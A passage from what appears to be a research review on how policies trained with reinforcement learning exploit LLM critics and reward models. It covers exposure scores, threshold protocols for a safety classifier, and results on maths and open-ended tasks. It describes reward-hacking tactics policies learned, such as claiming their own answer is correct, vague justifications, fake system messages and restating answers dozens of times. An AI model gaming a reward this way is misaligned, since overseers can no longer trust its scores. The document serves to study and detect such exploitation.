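The team's policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote any of the 14 patterns under study on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they trained it to write them more often. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. The team rotated these rates across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. This let them separate the effect of the policy's tendency to write a pattern from the effect of the critic's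 errors.

Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 steps, and each step used 256 responses, eight to each of 32 prompts. The critic's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four critics, the three versions of the policy, and hard or easy prompts. Nine more tried three other critics on hard prompts, and three used a policy with nothing planted. The team counted a pattern as exploited when wrong outputs that showed the pattern and were accepted by the critic rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

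The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in 6 of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in 2. Across the 24 runs with the four main critics, exposure separated exploited patterns from the rest with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for frequency alone. The false-positive rate is therefore already a good guide to which patterns are likely to be exploited, and exposure mainly helps predict which one the policy will exploit first.

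A critic's ordinary accuracy predicted whether policies would exploit it worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.379. In one comparison on hard prompts, policies exploited a critic with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in one of three. The more accurate critic accepted a response consisting of a single bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other model.

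#### A worked example

In six further runs, the team planted only two patterns each time, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In one of these runs, 2.16% of the policy's responses simply claimed on its own authority that the answer was correct, and the critic accepted such claims on 61% of problems. Another 0.39% offered a vague justification with no working, which the critic accepted on 90%. With 256 responses per step, the exposures are

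- claim of authority: 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61 ≈ 3.4
- vague justification: 256 × 0.0039 × 0.90 ≈ 0.9

The justification fools the critic more often when it appears, but the claim should earn nearly four times as many rewards at first. The policy did exploit the claim first, starting at step 50. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six of these runs, including two in which the policy first exploited the less frequent pattern because the critic accepted it much more often.

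Exposure also roughly predicts the start of exploitation. In the main runs, exploitation began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, after a few hundred wrongly rewarded responses. For the run above, this formula predicted step 81, with a 90% range of 43 to 151.

#### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

None of the 12 runs on easy prompts led to exploitation, although some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. The critics were equally strict on both kinds of prompt early in training, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns on each. The difference in exploitation comes from how GRPO scales rewards within a group.

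As the earlier example of eight traces showed, an accepted response gains most when the critic rejects the rest of its group. If the critic accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is +2.47 for a lone accepted response and +0.35 for each of seven. (The earlier figures of +2.65 and +0.38 are slightly larger because the team's software divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the variance.)

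On hard prompts, the critics that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of all responses early in training, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts they accepted almost two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy prompts also came from a different mix of sources, which may explain some of the difference.

The same reasoning suggests a better score than exposure. A pattern gains ground only if the critic accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average response. Call that average acceptance rate q₀. The team's refined score is

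p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

In the 24 main-critic runs, the refined score had an AUROC of 0.993. It also explains why exposure gave a wrong prediction in one of four extra runs. In each of these runs, the team blocked one pattern with a rule and used exposure to predict which pattern would replace it. Three predictions were correct. The fourth was a fake system message, which never spread. The critic accepted the message on 30% of problems, hardly more than its 26% acceptance rate for ordinary responses. The refined score didn't predict the replacement in that run either, but it ranked the correct pattern second, while exposure ranked it third.

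#### How far the result goes

This is strong evidence that the critic's flaws and the policy's habits have to be measured together, but weaker evidence about how a large training run would go, because the policy was very small, the problems all had whole-number answers, and the 14 patterns were already known. A more capable policy might develop a pattern that no detector recognises. The three runs with nothing planted showed no exploitation, so the experiment doesn't show that these patterns would emerge by themselves. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but that number isn't a general pass mark, because it applies to this policy over 300 steps and a longer run gives a rarer pattern more time to take hold.

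Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In the worked example, the vague justification had low exposure at the start, but it began spreading quickly at step 70 and had replaced the claim of authority by step 300. As in the other takeovers, the critic accepted the second exploit more often than the first. After fixing the top-ranked flaw, a developer should therefore recalculate exposure and examine the next flaw. They should also examine any pattern with a very high false-positive rate, even if the policy seldom writes it.

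### Checking the critic's reasons

A critic can give the right verdict for a bad reason, and a test that checks only verdicts won't reveal this. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and the other is a cold lecture about the amygdala. The critic correctly prefers the sympathetic one, but the reason it gives is that the response uses a bulleted list. A policy trained on many such verdicts might learn to write more lists.

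The team calls this spurious correctness and measures it as the share of right verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. On the three benchmarks, the rates were 59%, 37% and 62% for RRM-32B, compared with 40%, 20% and 37% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B's bad reasons could have caused its policy to collapse, although the two critics also differ in size and training. On the first benchmark, the rate was 12% for GPT-5 in thinking mode and 38% for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rates, but the team also used it to prepare the reference explanations and judge which reasons matched them.

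In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human explanations instead. They split each explanation into separate points and asked the critic for its own list of reasons. Another model then paired the two lists, using each reason at most once so that a vague remark couldn't match several points. Rationale consistency is the share of the human points that the critic also found, averaged over all cases.

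In one case, which involved adverts with a 100-character limit, human experts gave four reasons for preferring one response. OpenAI's o3 found three of them, including that the other response broke the limit. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response but found none of the four reasons. It praised the emoji and gave credit for a heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters, but it didn't count the characters.

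The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The other 60% of its reasons were not necessarily bad, because the model may have noticed real faults that the human experts left out. The measure is more useful for comparing critics. For example, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

Wang and colleagues also found that training a critic only on whether its verdicts were right made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they also rewarded good reasons, consistency rose to 0.37. A policy trained with the critic rewarded for both scored 69% on a creative writing test, compared with 62% for a policy trained with the verdict-only critic. The critic rewarded for both also gave more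 accurate verdicts on two benchmarks, so better reasons may not be the only cause of the higher writing score.

A developer can do a smaller version of this check by checking whether the critic's critiques of traces with a known error identify that error. Passing is only moderately reassuring, because the critic's written reason may not be what produced its score.

### Setting thresholds: the Jev protocol

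Some critics return a probability, so developers must decide how confident a verdict has to be before they trust it. Lee and colleagues developed a procedure for this using Jev, a commercial model that gives the probability p that a response is harmful. The policy's reward on harmful prompts is 1 − p. The critic's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and when it falls below a threshold, the response can go to a stronger judge.

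The team decided in advance to set the threshold at the lowest confidence at which Jev's verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. This came to 0.93. They then tested the threshold on 1,609 other responses with human labels. Jev was confident about four-fifths of them, and about 98% of those verdicts were right. But all 30 of the confident mistakes were harmful responses that Jev passed as safe, and these made up 11% of all the harmful responses in the set. An accuracy threshold alone would not have shown that all the mistakes were of a kind a policy could exploit.

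Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut the missed share to 1.9%, but it would have sent 63% of responses to the stronger judge. Changing critics wouldn't have helped much either, because two other safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, each missed about half of the same 30 responses. If the errors of Jev and Llama-Guard-3 were independent, both classifiers would have missed only about three of the same responses.

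The protocol continues into training because a fixed test can't show whether the policy will move towards errors the critic misses. The team compared the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299, using a separate judge to identify harmful responses. In one run, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of the total, while the share of those that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% to 18%. As a proportion of all responses, this undetected harm fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. The policy was becoming safer, and the share rose because the harm that Jev could detect fell faster than the harm it missed, a pattern that can be mistaken for exploitation.

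A run therefore passes the test if the amount of undetected harm clearly falls and fails if it clearly rises. Unclear cases go to human reviewers. Of 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, 7 passed and 4 were unclear. In two other runs, the team rounded the probability to 0 or 1. Both failed, with undetected harm rising from 2.4% to 3.9% in one and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The critic was the same with both reward formulas, so a developer has to test the formula along with the critic.

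The result depends on the choice of separate judge. When WildGuard provided the reward, one reference judge measured no change in undetected harm, while another measured a doubling in one of the two runs. Human reviewers considered only 13% of the suspected misses in their sample harmful. They identified 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. The stronger judge detected none of these, and two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each detected one.

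The team set all its criteria except the threshold rule after seeing these results, so those criteria still need testing on other critics. The offline part is cheap to repeat. When a new version of Jev came out, rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents. The new version made 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one, and the threshold of 0.93 still met the 95% rule. Choosing a new threshold by the same rule would have lowered it to 0.86, but that change depended on only one or two test items, so the team kept 0.93.

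## Training results when the critic judges whether an answer is correct

On problems with known answers, researchers can measure reward misalignment directly by checking the critic's verdicts against an answer key that it never sees.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang tested this on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters as policies. After some fine-tuning on worked solutions, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang then trained them with GRPO against eight frozen critics of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings of policy and critic. Each pairing had two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps, with 64 solutions per step and no KL penalty.

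Each critic read a problem and a solution and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", without the critic writing a critique. Wang rescaled the scores using labelled samples from the starting policies, so that a score of 0.7 would mean roughly a 70% chance that the answer was correct.

### Acceptance rose and accuracy didn't

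In all 11 pairings where Wang logged it, the critic accepted a growing share of the policy's held-out answers, but accuracy didn't rise to match. Average accuracy rose by at most 3.7 percentage points in any pairing, even at the best of 20 or more checks during training, and in several pairings it collapsed. The 0.5B policy trained with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, as its critic ended at 2% accuracy while the critic accepted practically all its answers.

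Such small policies might not improve much in 150 steps under any reward, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the critics do seem to be the reason it made no progress in the other runs. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be noise, so its failure to improve under the critics is weak evidence against them. Its collapses are stronger evidence, because training on the answer key caused nothing similar.

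Accuracy on the training samples overstated how much the policy had learned. With Qwen2.5-3B as the critic, the share of correct samples from the 1.5B policy rose from 51% to a peak of 74%. At step 50, Wang found that held-out accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling, as in training, but by only 3.5 points when the policy always chose its most likely next token, which is within the noise. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. This also happened early in training on the answer key, so it isn't a sign that the policy was exploiting the critic.

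### A fluent solution with one wrong sum

In one GSM8K problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. At step 57, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28. It then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the highest starting AUC of the eight critics, gave this solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

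Most of the answers the critic accepted by mistake were ordinary wrong solutions like this one. An LLM agent classified the first error in 220 accepted answers that the answer-checking program had marked wrong. In 127, the policy set up the problem incorrectly, in 54 it made an arithmetic error, and in 28 it misread a quantity. Wang found no trick phrases, and the accepted wrong answers weren't longer than the rejected ones.

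Probing with punctuation marks or stock openings would miss this weakness. The exposure score from Lyu and colleagues might also miss it, because the score only works with a pattern that a program can count. But the weakness was present before training, when Qwen2.5-7B accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 22% of the larger one's.

The gold labels also had some errors. In a check of 300 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong, 17 were right. One of these said that Bob could shuck 240 oysters in 2 hours, and the program took the last number, 2, as the answer instead of 240.

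### How soon exploitation starts and how far it goes

The critics had different false-positive rates at the start, so Wang compares them using the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the critic's false-positive rate before training and FPR is its current rate. The acceptance threshold stays where the critic initially accepts 80% of correct answers. At the start h is 0, and it reaches 1 if the critic accepts every wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-3B judged the 0.5B policy, the false-positive rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86, so h rose to about 0.81.

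Onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.3 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang also reports onsets for a threshold of 0.5. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. The table orders the pairings by the critic's starting AUC. It gives acceptance and accuracy on held-out answers at the start and at step 150.

| Critic | Policy | Starting AUC | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) | Onset (step) | Plateau |
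|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 | 23 | 0.65 |
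| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | not logged | 61 → 47 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 65 → 93 | 61 → 44 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 | 17 | 0.97 |

Critics with a higher starting AUC tended to have lower plateaus (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger critic also had the lower plateau, but size did not predict the plateau well across families. With the 0.5B policy, the three critics of 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Even Qwen2.5-7B ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers.

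Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC. The best candidate measured how steeply an answer's chance of being correct rose with the critic's raw score. It beat AUC on the first eight pairings, but on three new critics it put one pair in the wrong order, while AUC ranked all three correctly. A random ranking would be correct one time in six, so this is weak evidence for AUC.

### Critic quality or the capability gap

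Researchers disagree about whether exploitation depends on the critic's own accuracy or on how capable the critic is relative to the policy. Wang cites a 2026 study of debate training by Kenton and colleagues for the claim that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If exploitation depends on relative capability, a critic that is safe for today's policy could become unsafe as the policy gets more capable, even if the critic stays equally accurate on the policy's answers.

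Wang measures the capability gap as

gap = logit(critic's starting AUC) − logit(policy's starting accuracy)

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)). The gap is 2.40 for the 0.5B policy with Qwen2.5-3B and 1.49 for the 1.5B policy with Qwen2.5-7B. If a larger gap gave more protection, exploitation should have started later and gone less far with Qwen2.5-3B. In fact, it started at step 17 instead of step 45 and reached a plateau of 0.82 instead of 0.41. A second comparison, of the 0.5B policy with Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 1.5B policy with Qwen2.5-3B, pointed the same way. Wang had chosen both comparisons before training with Qwen2.5-3B.

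This is evidence against the simplest version of the gap theory, but it doesn't settle the dispute. With only two policies, the gap equals the critic's rescaled AUC plus one of two constants, so the two measures largely rise and fall together. The plateau's correlation was −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests, because the calculation treats the 12 pairings as independent although many share a critic or a policy.

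The experiment also barely tests critics that are clearly weaker than the policy, which is the case Kenton and colleagues describe. Only Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than its policy, and it was almost as good, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems compared with the policy's 61%. It also came from a different model family. Its plateau of 0.98 was close to the 0.97 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the critic Wang compared it with, but a plateau can't exceed 1, so there was almost no room for a worse result. A better test would pair several policies with critics that are much worse at the task.

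### The hidden-answer audit

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found similar exploitation with a different training method. Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the critic. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged them without a reference answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses, then trained the model to favor answers the critic had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low with a prompt that allowed only a brief reasoning trace.

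Zhou checked the answers to all 1,319 test problems against an answer key that was not used in judging or training. The critic's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

When a model judges its own answers, its acceptance rate could also rise because training has made it more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model judge answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before training and 89% of those produced after, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. In a control run, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead of using the critic's verdicts. The gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points.

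After training, critics that had played no part in it also accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. A rule that required Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Training the policy directly on this rule raised the share of its wrong answers that the rule accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't part of the rule, rose from 56% to 85%.

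#### Why low accuracy leaves more room for misalignment

If a is the policy's accuracy, F the critic's false-positive rate and M the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

gap = (1 − a)F − aM

F can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A policy that is usually right has a smaller maximum gap because it produces fewer wrong answers for the critic to accept. At 20% accuracy, the largest possible gap is 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the prompt allowed a full reasoning trace, starting accuracy was 84% on a related test set, so the largest possible gap was 16 points, and the gap after training was 9.

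Zhou calculates the limit from the policy's starting accuracy, because accuracy hardly changed in these runs. A limit calculated this way can be too low if accuracy falls during training. In Wang's study, the 0.5B policy started at 33% accuracy, which gives a limit of 67 points, but its accuracy collapsed, so its gap with OLMo-2-1B ended at 98 points.

The same training setup doesn't always lead to exploitation. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as policy and critic. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no real change in accuracy. In the other two, it didn't rise at all. One training run without exploitation is therefore only modest evidence that a critic is safe.

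#### Having the critic solve the problem first

Qwen3-4B can solve 93% of these problems on its own, so its poor verdicts weren't due to a lack of ability. When told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the critic to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. Hiding the policy's solution from the critic entirely gave about the same rate, and the critic still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

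Zhou attributes the improvement to the critic committing to an answer before the policy's solution can influence it. That may well be right, but the new procedure also replaced the critic's score with an exact-match check, and no experiment tests the two changes separately.

When the blind solution provided the training signal, the critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The change prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

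In effect, the critic writes its own answer key, so it has to be able to solve the problems. Zhou also had critics pick the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding tasks, and measured the gap between how often they accepted their pick and how often it passed the tests. Having the critic solve the task first narrowed this gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B but widened it from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out most proofs and explanations.

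### A critic that held up for 100 steps

The critic in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is FxAI-DM, which FuturixAI built from Qwen3.8-27B. It writes no text and uses a special output layer to give a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. The team asked it whether the policy's final answer was correct, once with the options in each order, and averaged the two results. They adjusted the resulting probability with two constants fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze the critic and the constants.

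For comparison, they also used the original Qwen3.8-27B as a critic, with the same prompt and calibration procedure, but read its ordinary next-token probabilities. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each critic on competition mathematics problems for 100 steps, or 25,600 samples per run.

The team measured calibration error by grouping the samples by score, comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers, and averaging the differences, weighted by group size. The error was 0.074 for FxAI-DM and 0.141 for the ordinary readout. Both critics had been calibrated on other models' answers, so FxAI-DM's calibration carried over fairly well to a new policy, even as that policy changed.

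The policy also improved on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary readout of Qwen3.8-27B | 75.5 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The random reward is a useful control because other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward is random. Here the random reward had almost no effect, so the improvement with FxAI-DM came from the content of its reward.

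It is less clear that better calibration made a better policy, because the 95% interval for the 1.3-point difference between the two critics is −0.5 to 3.1, which includes zero. Much of the ordinary readout's calibration error probably didn't matter. Its average reward was consistently 9 to 13 points below the policy's true accuracy, and an underestimate shared by a whole group cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The two critics also ranked right answers above wrong ones almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943.

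Average solution length on MATH500 rose from 837 to 1,056 tokens with FxAI-DM and to 1,049 with the answer key. Because the two increases are so similar, the longer solutions seem to be part of learning the task in this case rather than a sign of exploitation.

#### Harder problems

In another experiment, the team trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. FxAI-DM was now overconfident, giving the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct when only 17% were. The two constants had been fitted to problems of mixed difficulty and didn't suit a set where most answers were wrong.

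Even so, exploitation showed no sign of growing. The share of wrong answers that FxAI-DM judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. The reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. MATH500 accuracy rose by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for training on the answer key, though the difference could be noise.

FuturixAI tested its own critic and ran each reward only once. Two of Zhou's five Gemma runs also showed no exploitation, so the experiment is worth repeating with other random seeds and longer training.

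### A value network that kept its ranking accuracy

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of scorer, PPO's value network, in a method called Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO). Here the network estimates the probability that a solution will turn out to be correct. It doesn't write a critique or check a rubric, so the results may not carry over to an LLM critic that does.

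The policy and the value network both started from Qwen3-4B. The value network learned from 563,200 solutions over 800 steps of ordinary PPO, with a program checking the solutions against known answers. The team then froze the value network and used its scores to continue training the policy, with 1,024 solutions per step. The method is "reward-free" only in the sense that this later stage uses no answer key.

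Li and colleagues rescored solutions from different points in two runs and found no significant trend in the network's ranking accuracy (AUC) over 310 steps. But the share of solutions that earned a reward exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1 percentage points at the start and by 4.5 to 5.4 points at step 300. A scorer can therefore keep ranking solutions equally well while a threshold set at the start becomes too generous.

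#### How the policy exploited length

The network was biased against long solutions. Among correct solutions to the same problem, longer ones tended to score lower, and the same was true among incorrect solutions. When the team used the raw score as the reward, the policy's solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and held-out accuracy fell by 17 points.

The reward that worked was

r = 1 if v − b(ℓ) > τ, and 0 otherwise

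where v is the network's score, ℓ is the length of the solution and b(ℓ) is a correction for the length bias. The team fitted b(ℓ) and the threshold τ to 512 labelled solutions from the starting policy. They estimated the correction separately for right and wrong solutions before averaging, because long solutions really are wrong more often, and a simple correction would have removed that useful information too.

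The next table compares this reward with versions that used the corrected score directly. Accuracy is measured on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Reward | Steps | Change in solution length | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no length correction | 87 | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| Score, weak correction | 141 | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| Score, medium correction | 220 | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
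| Score, strong correction | 257 | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |
| Yes/no with length correction, average of three runs | 310–378 | within 13% | 25.7 | 21.2 |
| Answer key | 300 | roughly flat | 25.0 | 21.7 |

The policy's solutions got shorter with no correction. With a strong correction, they got longer until nearly all of them hit the length limit. The run with the strong correction briefly had the highest accuracy of any run, then fell well below its starting accuracy. AIME has only 30 problems, so individual figures are noisy, but the difference between 29.2% and 16.2% is large.

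In that run, the average score on the training samples stayed within 7.5 points of the policy's true accuracy on them, so the misalignment gap looked small even as the policy got worse on held-out problems. By step 250, a typical solution stated its answer 68 times, up from about two at the start.

A yes/no reward helps because a solution already above the threshold gains nothing from changing length further. It still needs the length correction. With a fixed threshold on the uncorrected score, solutions still became 20% shorter in 100 steps, and accuracy fell by about 4 points. The successful runs also used a stronger length correction than any of the runs with continuous scores, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the yes/no form.

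Li and colleagues report that RFPO matches training on the answer key. Averaged over four tests, one policy trained with RFPO scored 41.1% after 300 steps, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on the answer key. But the starting policy scored 40.0%, so even training on the answer key added less than two points. The runs are better evidence that the frozen network did not seriously harm the policy than that it improved the policy much.

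The network failed on solutions unlike those it had learned from. When the team limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% were finished, and only 21% of those the network scored above the threshold were correct. In a training run with this limit and the raw score as the reward, held-out accuracy fell from 49% to 39%, even though the policy solved more of its training problems.

### Possible reasons for the different results

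The four studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can rule out some simple explanations but can't establish the right one.

| Study | Labelled solutions used to prepare the scorer | Training signal | Solutions scored per run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | About 4,000, to rescale the scores | Rescaled probability | 9,600–16,000 | Exploitation in all 12 pairings |
| Zhou | None | Accepted answers preferred to rejected ones | About 1,000 | Exploitation in most runs |
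| *Calibrated Decision Rewards* | 1,024, to calibrate the scores | Calibrated probability | 25,600 | No sign of exploitation |
| Li and colleagues | 563,200 to train the network, 512 to calibrate it | Yes/no with length correction | At least 317,000 | Ranking held, acceptance became slightly too generous |

Run length doesn't explain the difference. In Wang's pairings, exploitation typically began after about 800 to 3,200 solutions. FxAI-DM scored 25,600 solutions and no exploitation appeared, though a longer run might still have exposed a flaw.

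Calibration can't be the whole explanation either. Wang rescaled the critics' scores before training, and the policies still exploited them. The ordinary readout of Qwen3.8-27B had almost twice FxAI-DM's calibration error, yet the policy trained on it improved. None of the four studies isolates the effect of calibration by comparing critics that rank answers equally well but differ in calibration.

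A large critic isn't enough to prevent exploitation. FxAI-DM was about 15 times the size of its policy, but so were three of the critics that Wang's 0.5B policy exploited. The RFPO network was only as large as its policy. Its many labelled solutions may have made up for this, since its ranking accuracy kept improving as it trained on more of them. But Li and colleagues didn't train policies against earlier versions of the network, so they didn't directly measure how much the labels protected it.

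The form of the reward has the best experimental support, because the RFPO runs changed it while keeping the same network and starting policy. But yes/no rewards aren't always safer. In Lee and colleagues' runs, rounding Jev's probability of harm to 0 or 1 increased undetected harm. The better choice probably depends on the critic's flaws, since rounding removes the incentive to keep raising a score but also discards the critic's uncertainty about borderline answers.

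Ranking accuracy fits the overall pattern fairly well. FxAI-DM and the RFPO network both had AUCs of about 0.96 on their policies' solutions, while the critics in Wang's study started between 0.68 and 0.89. These AUCs are pooled across problems, however. When Li and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, their network's AUC was 0.84. The policy also exploited this network, despite its high ranking accuracy, when the network's score was used as the reward without a yes/no cut-off.

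## Training results when the critic grades open-ended answers

Open-ended tasks, such as advising someone on managing diabetes while travelling, have many good answers and no answer key. To measure reward misalignment on them, researchers usually compare the critic's scores with those of a stronger LLM, the gold judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the policy answers a separate set of prompts every 20 training steps, and both the critic and a stronger judge from another model family grade each answer. If the critic's scores keep rising and the gold judge's don't, the policy has probably learned to exploit the critic. But the gold judge also makes mistakes, and training can make them more common too.

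### When the gold label can be wrong

Write the gold judge's score as g(y) = q(y) + e′(y), where q is true quality, as before, and e′ is the gold judge's own error. By the tilting model's covariance rule, with r as the critic reward,

rate of change of average gold score = rate of change of average quality + Cov(e′, r)

If the gold judge's errors are uncorrelated with the critic's scores, the last term is zero and the gold score tracks quality. If both judges overrate the same outputs, the term is positive, and the gold score can rise while quality falls. If the two judges make identical errors, their scores always match, so the measured gap is zero no matter how bad the policy becomes.

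Choosing a gold judge from another model family should reduce this overlap but doesn't remove it. In Zhou's experiments on school mathematics, critics from other families also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training.

Human judges can be fooled too, though the best-known evidence for this is now in doubt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. People typically had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. The researchers reported that training made the models more convincing but no more correct. When they rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

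In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the original paper's training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

Researchers can avoid depending on a gold judge by, for example, giving the critic a known flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add biases to a judge, which lets them see when the policy starts to earn reward from a bias. This helps researchers study how exploitation develops, but they can't use it to learn which flaws an ordinary critic has.

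### Critics trained to imitate a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used LLM judges to repeat the basic design of Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated responses to general user instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The team then trained critics, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples with the gold judge's ratings.

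Some critics learned to output only the score. The others, the reasoning critics, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score. They then had a round of reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold judge's score, ŝ is the critic's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A critic that gave no valid score got −1. This second round mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of unusable outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

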